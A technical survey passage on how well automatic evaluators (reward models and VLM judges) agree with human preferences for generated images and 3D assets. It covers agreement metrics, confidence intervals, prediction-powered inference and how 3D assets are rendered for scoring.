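For 3DGen-Bench's main test, Zhang and colleagues didn't use pairwise accuracy. They put the evaluator's two scores through a softmax, which for two numbers is the same as the sigmoid of the gap, and got a probability $p$ that the left asset wins. They then averaged

$$p\,q + (1-p)(1-q)$$

over all pairs, where $q$ is 1 if people chose the left asset and 0 if they chose the right one. The formula gives the chance that the evaluator would agree with people if it picked at random according to its own probabilities.

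The result depends on the scale of the scores. If an evaluator gives two assets 0.27 and 0.25, the gap is 0.02 and $p$ is 0.505. An evaluator that ranked every pair correctly, always with a gap of this size, would get a result of 0.505, barely above chance. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would raise the gap to 2 and both $p$ and the result to 0.88, without changing any ranking. An evaluator that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would get 0.503 on the first scale and 0.73 on the second.

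Zhang and colleagues report 0.505 for HPSv2.1 on text-to-3D pairs. The scale of the scores may explain this, because models of this kind compute an inner product that stays small unless it is multiplied by a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that HPSv2 gives similar images very close scores. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues don't state the scale on which they applied the softmax.

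Other figures in 3DGen-Bench fit it. PickScore gets 0.645 on the same pairs but ranks the generators slightly worse than HPSv2.1, with a tau of 0.422 against 0.478. On pairs from another dataset, 3DRewardDB, the two trade places: HPSv2.1 gets 0.675 and PickScore 0.505. It would be strange for both models' judgment to change that much between datasets, but a constant applied in one test and left out in the other would have this effect. OpenShape, which compares an asset's 3D points with the prompt, gets 0.500 on image-to-3D pairs and yet has a tau of 0.607. (Its values of tau are multiples of 1/55, so they probably cover only 11 of the 13 generators.)

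None of this proves that HPSv2.1 judges 3D assets well. Averaging over many prompts can produce a decent ranking of generators even when an evaluator often misjudges single pairs, as with the 65% evaluator. Zhang and colleagues have published the assets and votes, so anyone could check by running HPSv2.1 again and counting how many pairs it orders in agreement with the votes.

Even on a sensible scale, the measure rewards overconfidence. If people prefer the left asset 60% of the time, an evaluator that correctly reports 0.6 averages 0.52, while one that reports 1.0 averages 0.60. The measure also favors 3DGen-Score over HPSv2.1 and OpenShape, because Zhang and colleagues trained 3DGen-Score, but not the other two, through the same softmax, so it learned to produce score gaps of a suitable size. Pairwise accuracy avoids these problems. A developer who needs probabilities can instead use a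 separate set of votes to fit one multiplier for each evaluator's scores before comparing the evaluators.

### New prompts and new generators

A test should contain prompts that weren't in the evaluator's training data. If the votes are split at random, votes on assets from the same prompt can end up in both the training and test sets, and the evaluator could do well by memorizing which assets won. Zhang and colleagues instead split the prompts into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 9:1:2. Asaria and colleagues similarly split their data by photographed object.

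Splitting the data by prompt leaves the same generators in both the training and test sets. An evaluator can learn that a certain generator's smooth, slightly glossy surfaces usually win, which won't help it judge a new generator. To test for this, a developer has to keep every output of at least one generator out of the training set. Zhang and colleagues left out InstantMesh, a newer image-to-3D generator, and paired its assets with those of the 13 others. 3DGen-Score scored 0.780 on these pairs, compared with 0.767 on familiar generators. This is encouraging, but 130 pairs are too few to rule out a drop of several points.

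### Swapping the order

A VLM judge that sees both outputs at once can have a position bias, so the developer should show it every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. About a quarter of the verdicts on Asaria and colleagues' meshes changed with the order. A reward model that scores each output alone can't have this bias.

They discarded those verdicts, whereas *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) keeps them. In that paper, a language model compares pairs of websites in both orders, and its accuracy is its average agreement with people over the two passes. The choice affects the result considerably. Suppose a judge picks the same output in both orders for 74 of 100 pairs and matches people on 60 of these. Discarding the other 26 pairs gives 60/74, or 81%. Averaging gives 73%, because one order matches people and the other doesn't in each of those 26 pairs, which adds 13 matches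 to the 60.

The lower figure applies if the developer will use a single verdict on every pair. The higher one applies if the developer will act only on consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to people, but it means little without the share of pairs that remain. The discarded pairs are mostly the close ones, so even an unstable judge can reach high accuracy on the easiest comparisons that are left.

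### How many pairs a test needs

For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ independent pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 70%, the interval extends about 4.5 points either way, from 65.5% to 74.5%. Halving its width takes four times as many pairs. For small tests, or accuracies near 100%, the Wilson interval is better because it never goes above 100%. Asaria and colleagues used it for the 83% agreement between their two judges and got 76% to 89%.

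A small test set can give a misleading agreement rate even without overfitting. Asaria and colleagues also tried a simple score for the soundness of a mesh, based on properties such as whether its surface is closed. It agreed with one of the VLM judges on 62% of all 262 pairs, but on only 52% of the 98 pairs from held-out objects. The score uses fixed rules that weren't fitted to the data, so the gap must come from which objects happened to be in the smaller set rather than from overfitting.

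The formula assumes that pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt often aren't. If an evaluator misinterprets "a chair made of glass", it will probably get most of the pairs for that prompt wrong. Resampling by prompt accounts for this. Each resample draws as many prompts as the original test had, at random and with repeats allowed, and includes all of a prompt's pairs each time it is drawn. After a few thousand resamples, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95% of their accuracies.

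The interval widens more when the evaluator's errors on pairs from the same prompt are more strongly correlated. With 400 pairs from 40 prompts and a correlation of 0.2, it grows from 4.5 to about 7.5 points either way, which is the precision that about 143 independent pairs would give. When Asaria and colleagues resampled their 60 objects, the range for the mesh score widened only from 56–68% to 55–69%.

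When two evaluators take the same test, comparing their separate intervals wastes information, because only the pairs that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If evaluator A gets 70% of 400 pairs right and evaluator B gets 73%, B might be right on 32 pairs that A gets wrong, and A on 20 that B gets wrong. The 3-point difference then has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it is too small to conclude that B is better. The margin would be more than 6 points if each evaluator had judged a different set of 400 pairs.

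### Correcting a win rate with human votes

A developer often wants to know how much people prefer a new generator to the old one. Suppose the evaluator compares 10,000 pairs of outputs and picks the new generator in 62% of them. If the developer treats these choices as human votes, the estimate is 62% with a margin of error of about one percentage point. But that margin covers only random sampling error. If the evaluator is biased towards the new generator's style, comparing more pairs won't remove the bias.

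Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a small set of human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Here, people vote on 500 further pairs from the same source, and the evaluator judges these pairs too. It picks the new generator in 61% of them, and people pick it in 54%. The evaluator overstates the win rate by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%. In symbols,

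$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the evaluator's verdict (1 for the new generator, 0 for the old), $Y$ is the human vote, $N$ is the number of pairs that only the evaluator judged, and $n$ is the number that people judged as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the second term the rectifier. The 95% interval is

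$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

while the 500 votes on their own would give $1.96\sqrt{\sigma_Y^2/n}$, or 4.4 points either way. With $N$ at 10,000, the second term under the root is tiny. The correction therefore pays off if the difference between verdict and vote varies less than the votes themselves.

This condition is hard to meet for yes-or-no verdicts. The difference is zero when evaluator and voter agree and plus or minus one when they don't, so its variance is roughly the rate of disagreement. When votes are nearly even, their variance is about 0.25, so the evaluator must match more than about 75% of individual votes, or the corrected interval will be wider than the one from the votes alone. Poor predictions therefore reduce efficiency in this basic version, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes them as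 merely failing to improve it.

PPI++, a refinement summarised in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), fixes this by adjusting how much the predictions contribute. In the example, the estimate becomes 54% plus a weight times the difference between 62% and 61%. A weight of one gives the earlier 55%, and a weight of zero ignores the evaluator. The best weight depends on how well the verdicts track the votes. The table shows the margins for different levels of agreement on the 500 pairs, with the example's other numbers unchanged.

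| Evaluator matches the vote | Basic margin | Margin with the best weight | Equivalent number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | ±5.2 points | ±4.2 points | 540 |
| 75% | ±4.4 points | ±3.8 points | 650 |
| 85% | ±3.5 points | ±3.2 points | 940 |
| 90% | ±2.9 points | ±2.7 points | 1,300 |

There are other ways to use the same human sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) examines two quantities estimated from it: how often people prefer an output given the judge's verdict, and how often the judge errs given the human vote. If the evaluator in the example matches 75% of the votes, a correction based on the first gives 54.5% and one based on the second gives 56%, so the choice of method matters much less than having the votes. The paper's own test covered three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 votes each, and used only a tenth of those votes for calibration.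 With fewer than 50 votes, even a 90% interval from the votes alone extends about 12 points each way, and adding a judge of ordinary quality can't narrow it enough to be useful.

### When the correction saves votes

When evaluator verdicts are plentiful and optimally weighted, they reduce the number of human votes needed by a share equal to the squared correlation between verdicts and votes. If each side wins about half the time, that correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human votes on chatbot answers, which would give a correlation of 0.37 and a reduction of about 13%.

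Measured savings are of the same order. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) cut the number of human votes by up to 12.2% with an off-the-shelf evaluator and up to 24.8% with one they fine-tuned. Their evaluators ranged from a 2-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues also show that a developer can predict the saving from the data, so a small pilot is enough to tell whether the method is worthwhile.

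Better evaluators can raise these figures only up to a limit, because the random part of a person's vote is unpredictable. If two raters agree on a share $a$ of evenly matched pairs, the largest possible saving in human labels is $2a - 1$. At the 65.3% agreement among ImageReward's annotators, even a perfect evaluator would save at most 31%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives a related limit for judges no more accurate than the model they evaluate. Using such a judge is at best equivalent to doubling the number of human labels, and the savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

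All of these savings come from tests on language models. *AutoEval Done Right* also used prediction-powered inference to rank computer vision models, and got more accurate estimates and narrower confidence intervals than human labels alone gave, but its pairwise votes compared chatbots. The mathematics also applies to images and 3D assets, but the size of the saving depends on how well the evaluator matches people's judgments of them.

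The method also requires generating thousands of extra pairs, which can cost more than collecting votes. Zhang and colleagues spent four weeks on eight A100 processors to make 11,220 assets, or roughly half a processor-hour each. Their annotators produced about 239,000 raw votes and scores for $4,700, or about two cents each. At those rates, generating 10,000 extra pairs would take nearly 10,000 processor-hours. If the evaluator matches people 75% of the time, those pairs would improve the estimate about as much as 150 more votes would. The correction makes sense for a developer who already has the assets or whose generator takes seconds, but otherwise it's cheaper to collect more human votes.

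Even where it saves few votes, the correction protects against a biased evaluator. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently and found that its intervals contained the true value as often as they should, whereas treating predictions as real outcomes gave invalid results. For the guarantee to hold, the pairs that people judge must be a random sample of the same kind as the rest, so a developer can't send them only the pairs on which the evaluator was unsure and then use the plain formula. The evaluator also must not have been trained on the votes used to correct it, because it would look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

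Public voting sites can unintentionally break the first condition because many choose the next match-up based on earlier results, for example to determine which of two nearly tied generators is better. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* points out that most versions of the method assume sampling doesn't depend on earlier votes, and proposes a version that allows it to.

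The correction also applies only to one comparison. The 7 points in the example measure the evaluator's bias for one new generator against one old one. The evaluator may overrate the next version's style even more, especially if the developer trained that version against the evaluator. Comparing twenty versions with a baseline, at 500 human votes each, would take 10,000 votes. The method also corrects only the average, so it can't identify which of the evaluator's 10,000 verdicts were wrong. A developer who filters outputs or trains on the scores still relies on the evaluator's uncorrected judgment of each image.

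## Agreement with people on images

In published tests, automatic evaluators match people's judgments on from under 25% to over 95% of image pairs. Much of that spread comes from differences between the tests. HPSv3, for example, agrees with people on 85% of pairs in one test and 59% in another.

### The first published figures

In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported that ImageReward gave the higher score to the preferred image in 65.1% of 6,399 test pairs. The pairs came from annotators' rankings and excluded ties. Two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so ImageReward matched an annotator about as often as another annotator would have.

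Kirstain and colleagues reported that PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy on 500 pairs of images, each from a different prompt. If only the user or only the model declared a tie, the pair earned half credit. Human experts matched the users' choices 68.0% of the time. PickScore's 2.5-point lead is within sampling error for 500 pairs.

Wu and colleagues then reported 83.3% for HPSv2 on their own test set of 153,000 comparisons, where a single annotator reached 78.1%.

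Each team used its own test, so the 18-point rise in these numbers within months may not be due only to better reward models. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares all three models and HPSv3 on the same 54,170 image pairs from four datasets. Three of the datasets come from the developers of ImageReward, HPSv2 and HPSv3. The fourth, GenAI-Bench, focuses on prompts that combine several objects and attributes. The table shows how often (in %) each model scored the human-preferred image higher.

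| Reward model | ImageReward data | HPSv2 data | HPSv3 data | GenAI-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.2 | 74.0 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 65.3 |
| PickScore | 62.7 | 79.4 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| HPSv2 | 65.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 70.1 |
| HPSv3 | 67.0 | 85.4 | 76.0 | 71.0 | 74.8 |

When both are tested on the same data, HPSv2's lead over ImageReward shrinks from 18 points to 5. The average weights the four datasets equally regardless of size. Feng and colleagues don't report the number of pairs per dataset, a rule for ties or a human ceiling. Wu and colleagues' comparisons alone outnumber the 54,170 pairs, so Feng and colleagues must have merged or sampled them. If they merged the ten annotators' rankings into one, the labels are closer to majority votes, and the human ceiling is higher than it would be for single votes.

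### Why one model's accuracy changes between tests

All four models do best on the HPSv2 data, by roughly 9 to 15 points. That test compares some images from weak early generators such as GLIDE with much better ones, and annotators rarely disagreed about those pairs. An evaluator gets them right by detecting that one image is badly flawed.

On the ImageReward data, by contrast, the four models score within 4.3 points of each other, and all are close to the 65.3% agreement between annotators. Correcting for raters' mistakes with the formula for independent errors raises HPSv3's score from 67.0% to about 81% agreement with the underlying preference, and the ImageReward model's from 65.2% to about 77%. By the same formula, a single annotator agrees with the underlying preference 78% of the time. These corrected figures are probably too high. Still, a score of 67% on this test may reflect better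 judgment than 80% on the HPSv2 data.

A model also has an advantage on votes collected the same way as its training votes. HPSv3 leads PickScore by 10.4 points on its own data but by only 1.0 on GenAI-Bench. ImageReward beats PickScore by 2.4 points on its own data and trails it by 5.5 to 6.9 points everywhere else. The advantage can exist even if no test image appears in the training set, because both sets share the same labelling rules, similar raters and the same generators. For a developer with a new generator and a different audience, GenAI-Bench is probably a better guide than results on a model's own data.

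Another result in the same paper suggests that these tests depend heavily on coarse features. Feng and colleagues built a reward model that scores an image before its generator has finished it. They tested it by mixing the generator's internal representation of each image (20%) with random noise (80%). The version built on the generator FLUX.1-dev still agreed with people on 70.0% of pairs on average, as often as HPSv2 did with clean images. That much noise hides most fine detail, so layout, colour and the general subject are apparently enough to predict most of these votes.

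Compared with HPSv3 on clean images, the noisy version scores about 4 points lower on each of the three developers' datasets and 8 points lower on GenAI-Bench. The larger drop on GenAI-Bench would be expected if its prompts require a closer look. The two models also differ in other ways, so noise may not account for the whole gap.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues released Multimodal RewardBench 2 in late 2025. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of images. They kept pairs on which experts strongly agreed and reported human accuracy above 90%, so differences in taste can't explain a model's low score.

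Kao and colleagues report that ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore agree with people on only 53.0% to 57.4% of the pairs. The newer HPSv3 and UnifiedReward reach 59.4% and 59.8%, but with 1,000 pairs the margin of error is about 3 points, so their lead over the best older model could be due to chance. The next table compares the results for reward models and VLM judges with the same evaluators' accuracy on the test sets of PickScore and HPSv3. The VLM judges in the first three rows saw both images at once.

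| Evaluator | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | PickScore test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with criteria learned from HPSv3 votes | 70.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash leads HPSv3 by 11.4 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 and trails it by 8.4 on HPSv3's own test. When Kao and colleagues gave Gemini criteria learned from 256 of the HPSv3 votes, its accuracy on the HPSv3 test rose from 65.6% to 70.0%, which closed about half of the gap. Its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 didn't change. Part of HPSv3's lead on its own test therefore comes from training on the preferences of that particular group of annotators, and a short list of written criteria can convey much of what it learned from them.

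Kao and colleagues also list PickScore at 63.8% and HPSv2 at 70.5% on PickScore's own test. They probably swapped the two figures, since Kirstain and colleagues published 70.5% for PickScore.

How ties are counted can affect measured agreement more than the choice of evaluator. Qwen3-VL-8B matches people on 59.4% of pairs when given both images together, but on only 26.5% when it rates each image separately. Half credit for ties raises the second figure to 58.0%, which implies that the model gave both images the same rating in 63% of pairs. Where its ratings differed, it agreed with people about 72% of the time. The same ratings can therefore give an accuracy of 26.5%, 58% or 72%. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B tied more often, on 69% of pairs, and its accuracy without credit for ties was lower, at 22.4%.

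The small Qwen model reached 62.5% agreement with people when it used criteria learned from votes and its scores came from answer probabilities instead of written ratings. It still rated each image separately.

### Spatial relations

*Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an evaluator can detect wrong spatial relations between objects. GPT-5 wrote prompts that place several objects in relation to each other, then changed one or more of the relations, for example by moving an object from left to right. The same generator made an image from each version, and people checked the results. The evaluator should give the higher score to the image that follows the original prompt.

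These labels record whether an image is correct, regardless of whether people like it. Every pair has one right answer, so there are no ties and the highest possible accuracy should be close to 100%.

On 365 such pairs, ImageReward was right 47.9% of the time, PickScore 50.9% and HPSv2.1 46.3%, all within the 45% to 55% range where coin flips would usually land. UnifiedReward reached 60.5% and HPSv3 65.2%. HPSv3 was right more often when two or three relations were wrong (69.7%) than when only one was (60.6%).

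Some general VLMs already do this task well. GPT-5 scored 89.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 60.2% with 7 billion parameters to 76.4% with 72 billion. Developers who want to check object positions in images today have little reason to use a preference model, except that calling a large VLM millions of times during training is expensive.

To address the cost, Tang and colleagues trained SpatialScore, a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, on more than 80,000 pairs of this kind. It scored 95.8%. They say it surpasses the leading proprietary models, but it beat Gemini by only two or three pairs out of 365. The test pairs also come from the same procedure and three generators as the training pairs, which favours SpatialScore. Still, the jump from 60.2% to 95.8% is too large to dismiss, and a small VLM can evidently learn to check spatial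 relations if its training pairs require it.

### Encoders, votes and the single score

Su and colleagues tested visual understanding by giving a reward model the same image with a right caption and a wrong one, and counting how often it scored the right one higher. This helps to separate the possible causes, because the image's attractiveness can't explain why one caption scores higher.

For the older models, the encoder is the main cause of spatial errors. On WhatsUp, a set of photographs that tests positions such as "above" and "to the left of", CLIP scores 48.9% without any training on votes. PickScore and HPSv2, which were fine-tuned from CLIP on votes, score 50.6% and 50.0%, so the votes neither caused the problem nor fixed it. Encoders of this kind are known to treat a caption as a bag of words, so they barely distinguish "a cup on a book" from "a book on a cup". ImageReward uses a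 different encoder but scores only 52.0%. In a counting test, all of these models score between 52.8% and 57.8%.

HPSv3, which uses a VLM, does much better on positions, at 85.9%, but scores only 62.7% on the counting test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 97.0% and 70.5% on the same two tests without any preference training. Across all the visual tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averages 89.4% and HPSv3 76.5%. The order reverses on ImageReward's votes, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 56.6% and HPSv3 66.8%, so a model that does very well on visual tests can still be poor at predicting which images people prefer.

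Su and colleagues attribute the 13-point difference in visual understanding to damage from preference training, assuming that HPSv3 started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Ma and colleagues name the earlier Qwen2-VL as the starting model, so the difference may not come from training alone. On Tang and colleagues' spatial test, by contrast, HPSv3 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 5 points.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Su and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small VLM, Qwen3-2B, on ImageReward's votes and tracked both its visual understanding and how accurately it predicted votes. Its visual understanding fell whether they trained the whole network, only its last four layers, or small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models didn't restore it. They preserved most of it by training the model's probability of answering "Yes" to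 "Is this a good image of …?" instead of adding a scoring network, but that version predicted votes about 2 points less accurately.

Their explanation combines the training votes with the single score. Split the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$ into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all prompts, which captures how good it looks whatever the user asked for, and $m(x,c)$ is the part that depends on the prompt. For an ordinary pair, training widens the gap

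$$r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c) = \big[a(x_w) - a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\big]$$

If the winning image is usually also the better-looking one, the model can fit the votes through the appearance term $a$ alone. When one image $x$ has a right caption $c_w$ and a wrong caption $c_l$, the appearance term cancels and the score gap is $m(x,c_w) - m(x,c_l)$, so the model can improve only by matching image and text.

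Su and colleagues added 37,444 such caption pairs to 119,765 ordinary pairs from ImageReward's data. They made most of the added pairs from existing datasets of questions and statements about images, for example by changing a count by one or swapping "left" and "right", so they needed no new annotation. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model matched 66.3% of ImageReward's test votes, nearly the same as HPSv3's 66.8%. It scored much higher on visual understanding than any other reward model they tested that was trained on human votes.

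The reward model was also used as a filter to choose the best of 50 images per prompt from the generator SD-Turbo. The image it scored highest was correct 64.5% of the time on GenEval, an automatic test of objects, counts, colours and positions, compared with 62.4% for the next-best method. This gain is much smaller than the gain in visual understanding, perhaps because a filter can't find a correct image if the generator hasn't made one.

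### Cultural expectations

People also expect images to show things that the prompt doesn't mention, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) tested evaluators on pairs of images from CulturalFrames, a collection of generated images with human scores for how well they fit the prompt and its cultural setting. The prompts cover family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and holidays in ten countries, and the images come from four generators. Chang and Chen removed ties and close calls, the roughly 9% of pairs with the smallest difference in human score, which left 3,323 pairs and made the test easier. They don't report how well a human rater would do on the remaining pairs.

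PickScore agreed with people on 68.0% of pairs. CLIPScore, the similarity that CLIP computes without preference training, agreed on 52.6%, and GPT-4o agreed on 72.5%. VQAScore, which uses the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt, agreed on 76.8%. Chang and Chen trained their own reward model on about 70% of the pairs, and it agreed on 83.5%.

The lead of Chang and Chen's model over VQAScore is uncertain, partly because only their model was trained on votes of this kind. The evaluators may also have been tested on different pairs. The published accuracies for Chang and Chen's model and its variants all correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of 545, about the size of their test split, but none of the accuracies for the other four evaluators do.

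PickScore's 68.0% on cultural prompts is only slightly below its 70.0% on GenAI-Bench, although the drop would probably be larger if the test still included close calls. VQAScore's 9-point lead over PickScore suggests that a VLM has relevant knowledge that PickScore lacks. It doesn't show whether this gap comes from PickScore's encoder or the votes it was trained on, since the two evaluators differ in both.

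Instructions also seem to affect how well a model agrees with people. Chang and Chen's model receives a fixed instruction to look for local customs and objects and to penalise stereotypes. Without it, the model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 74.7%, below that of VQAScore. Chang and Chen trained the model with the instruction and removed it only for testing, so the unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop. A developer with a VLM judge can still try a similar instruction before collecting any votes.

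### Southeast Asian images

As a side task in a larger project, *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (Cahyawijaya, Limkonchotiwat et al., 2026) compared four reward models to find one that could filter training images from Southeast Asia. The comparison used human ratings from SEA-VL, a dataset of images from the region. All four models gave the higher score to the image that people had rated higher in fewer than half of 500 pairs: VisionReward-Image in 46.6%, UnifiedReward in 44.2%, ImageReward in 39.4% and HPSv2 in 38.4%.

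Guessing would produce a result between about 45.6% and 54.4%. VisionReward-Image's result is consistent with guessing, but ImageReward and HPSv2 ranked the images in the opposite order to people more often than chance can explain.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues derived these labels from ratings of separate images rather than from pairwise votes. They rescaled each image's ratings to a range from 0 to 1, averaged them across categories, and sampled pairs in which one image had a higher average than the other. Their procedure doesn't require the two images to share a prompt. The ratings also reflect differences in how strict raters are, and many of the pairs may be very close. This noise pulls accuracy towards 50% but can't push it below.

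Ties could explain part of UnifiedReward's result. Its written ratings come in discrete steps, so two images can get the same score, and the test counts a pair as correct only if the better image scores strictly higher. If 20% of the pairs were tied, giving half credit for ties would raise its accuracy from 44.2% to 54.2%. ImageReward and HPSv2 almost never give tied scores, so ties can't explain their results.

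Differences between prompts could explain the reversal, because a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common zero point. Suppose a model gives high scores to elaborate festival scenes and low scores to plain dishes of food, but generators get the festivals wrong more often. The model would then reverse people's order across the two groups, even if it ranked the images for each prompt correctly. The test can't distinguish this effect from a real bias against regional imagery, or show whether such a bias comes from the votes, the encoder or the single score. Votes on pairs of images that share a prompt would at least distinguish the effect from the bias.

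Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose UnifiedReward for their filter because it was faster than VisionReward-Image, and kept images with a rating of 3 or more. Based on their own evidence, they had little reason to expect the filter to keep the images people rated higher.

### Unrequested polish

The split between $a(x)$ and $m(x,c)$ also suggests what may happen when a user wants a plain or ugly picture. Suppose that a polished portrait has an image-only score of 3 and a badly lit snapshot has a 1. For the prompt "a badly lit snapshot of my uncle", the snapshot fits better and gains 1.5 points from the prompt-dependent part, while the portrait gains nothing. The portrait still wins, by 3 to 2.5. (The numbers are invented.)

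Kao and colleagues report that standard reward models tend to favour bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and human subjects. In their example of a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, HPSv3 gave a high score to an image that included an unrequested person. Su and colleagues show a generator trained against HPSv3 producing a photorealistic portrait on black from a prompt for a flat vector logo on a white background.

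Both examples come from generators already trained against HPSv3, and each image differs from a better answer in several ways, so they don't show how much brightness or a pretty face adds to the score. A developer can measure this by changing one property of an image, such as its brightness, saturation or resolution, and scoring it again. The change in score shows how sensitive the reward model is to that property, but the developer needs votes on the same pairs to find out whether people share the preference. The same method works for depicted people if the developer varies only their apparent age or skin colour and the prompt mentions neither. In this case, agreement with the voters wouldn't rule out bias, because the voters may be biased too.

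A developer needs only two images and two prompts to test whether a reward model favours polish even when the prompt specifies a plain image. The model scores a polished image and a plain one, first against a prompt for a polished image and then against a prompt for a plain one. If the polished image scores higher both times, its polish has outweighed the prompt. Caption pairs like those of Su and colleagues might help, but theirs cover colours, positions and counts, not style.

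## How a 3D asset is shown to an automatic evaluator

Most automatic evaluators score a 3D asset only from rendered views, and someone has to choose the camera position, lighting and background for those views. The same evaluator can therefore give the same asset a different score when a developer moves the camera. An image reward model, by contrast, scores the same picture that people voted on.

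Evaluators judge pictures of an asset because image encoders are much better than encoders that read shapes directly. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason for building both of their evaluators on pictures. When they tested OpenShape, which reads an asset's points in space, its ranking of text-to-3D generators was almost unrelated to people's ranking (a Kendall's tau of 0.029), although it did much better on image-to-3D generators. They also tried VLMs that take coloured points as input. These models named the object, and ChatGPT compared the name with the prompt. This comparison measures little about quality, since "a wooden chair" describes a well-made chair and a crooked one equally well.

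### What the pictures leave out

Four cameras placed around a table, level with its top, show neither the top nor the underside. Extra cameras above and below solve this for a table, but not for an object with deep folds or an interior. *3D-DefectBench* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car with a convincing shell but shapeless blobs where the seats and dashboard should be. A camera outside the car can show the cabin only through the windows, if at all.

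Pictures also hide the structure of the mesh. Two meshes of the same shape can look identical even if one has a hundred times as many triangles, which matters a lot to a game developer. A program can instead count the triangles in the file and check whether the surface is closed, as Asaria and colleagues did for their mesh score.

Some generators paint highlights and shadows into the texture, a defect known as baked lighting. The asset looks right as long as the scene's light comes from the direction the painted shadows imply. If a game lights it from the other side, the shadows point the wrong way. Pictures under a single light may never reveal this defect, which labellers found in 44% of the assets in 3D-DefectBench.

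### The Janus problem

Many text-to-3D generators are built without 3D training examples. They use a text-to-image generator to adjust an asset until its rendered views fit the prompt, but the text-to-image generator has learned little about how one view should relate to another. If every view of "a corgi" looks more convincing with a face in it, the corgi may end up with a face on each side. Researchers call this the Janus problem, after the Roman god with two faces.

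An evaluator that scores each view separately and averages the results can reward a 3D asset for having a face on every side, because each view looks fine on its own and the defect shows only when the views are compared. In an invented example, a normal corgi scores 0.9 from the front, 0.7 from each side and 0.5 from behind, where little but fur is visible, for an average of 0.7. A corgi with four faces looks like a good front view from every direction, so it averages 0.9. Using the lowest score instead of the average widens the gap, since the four-faced corgi still scores 0.9 and the normal one drops to 0.5.

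Averaging also reduces the effect of a defect visible from only one side. A hole that lowers the score of one view by 0.4 lowers the average of four views by 0.1 and the average of 14 views by 0.03, so adding cameras can make the evaluator less sensitive to the hole. Zhang and colleagues averaged four views when they tested HPSv2.1, PickScore and other image-based metrics on 3D assets. Poor results for those metrics may therefore come partly from the averaging.

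To catch a repeated face, an evaluator has to process the views together or know where each camera stood.

### 3DGen-Score, step by step

3DGen-Score takes a prompt and processes eight views of an asset together: four colour views and four normal maps from the same kind of camera circuit. Three encoder modules, all starting from the same large CLIP model, turn these inputs into vectors. The prompt module has one encoder for text and one for images, so 3DGen-Score can judge assets made from either. The second module encodes the four colour views as a set, and the third does the same for the normal maps.

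Five formulas then produce a score for each criterion the annotators voted on. Here $E_p$, $E_r$ and $E_n$ are the vectors for the prompt, the colour views and the normal maps.

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Geometry plausibility | $\sigma_1 \, E_p \cdot E_n$ |
| Prompt-asset alignment | $\sigma_2 \, E_p \cdot E_r$ |
| Geometry-texture coherence | $\sigma_3 \, E_n \cdot E_r$ |
| Geometry details | $W_n \cdot E_n + b_n$ |
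| Texture quality | $W_r \cdot E_r + b_r$ |

The constants $\sigma$, weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned during training. The first three scores are similarities, as in PickScore, and the other two are linear predictors modelled on the LAION aesthetic predictor. The offsets cancel when 3DGen-Score compares two assets.

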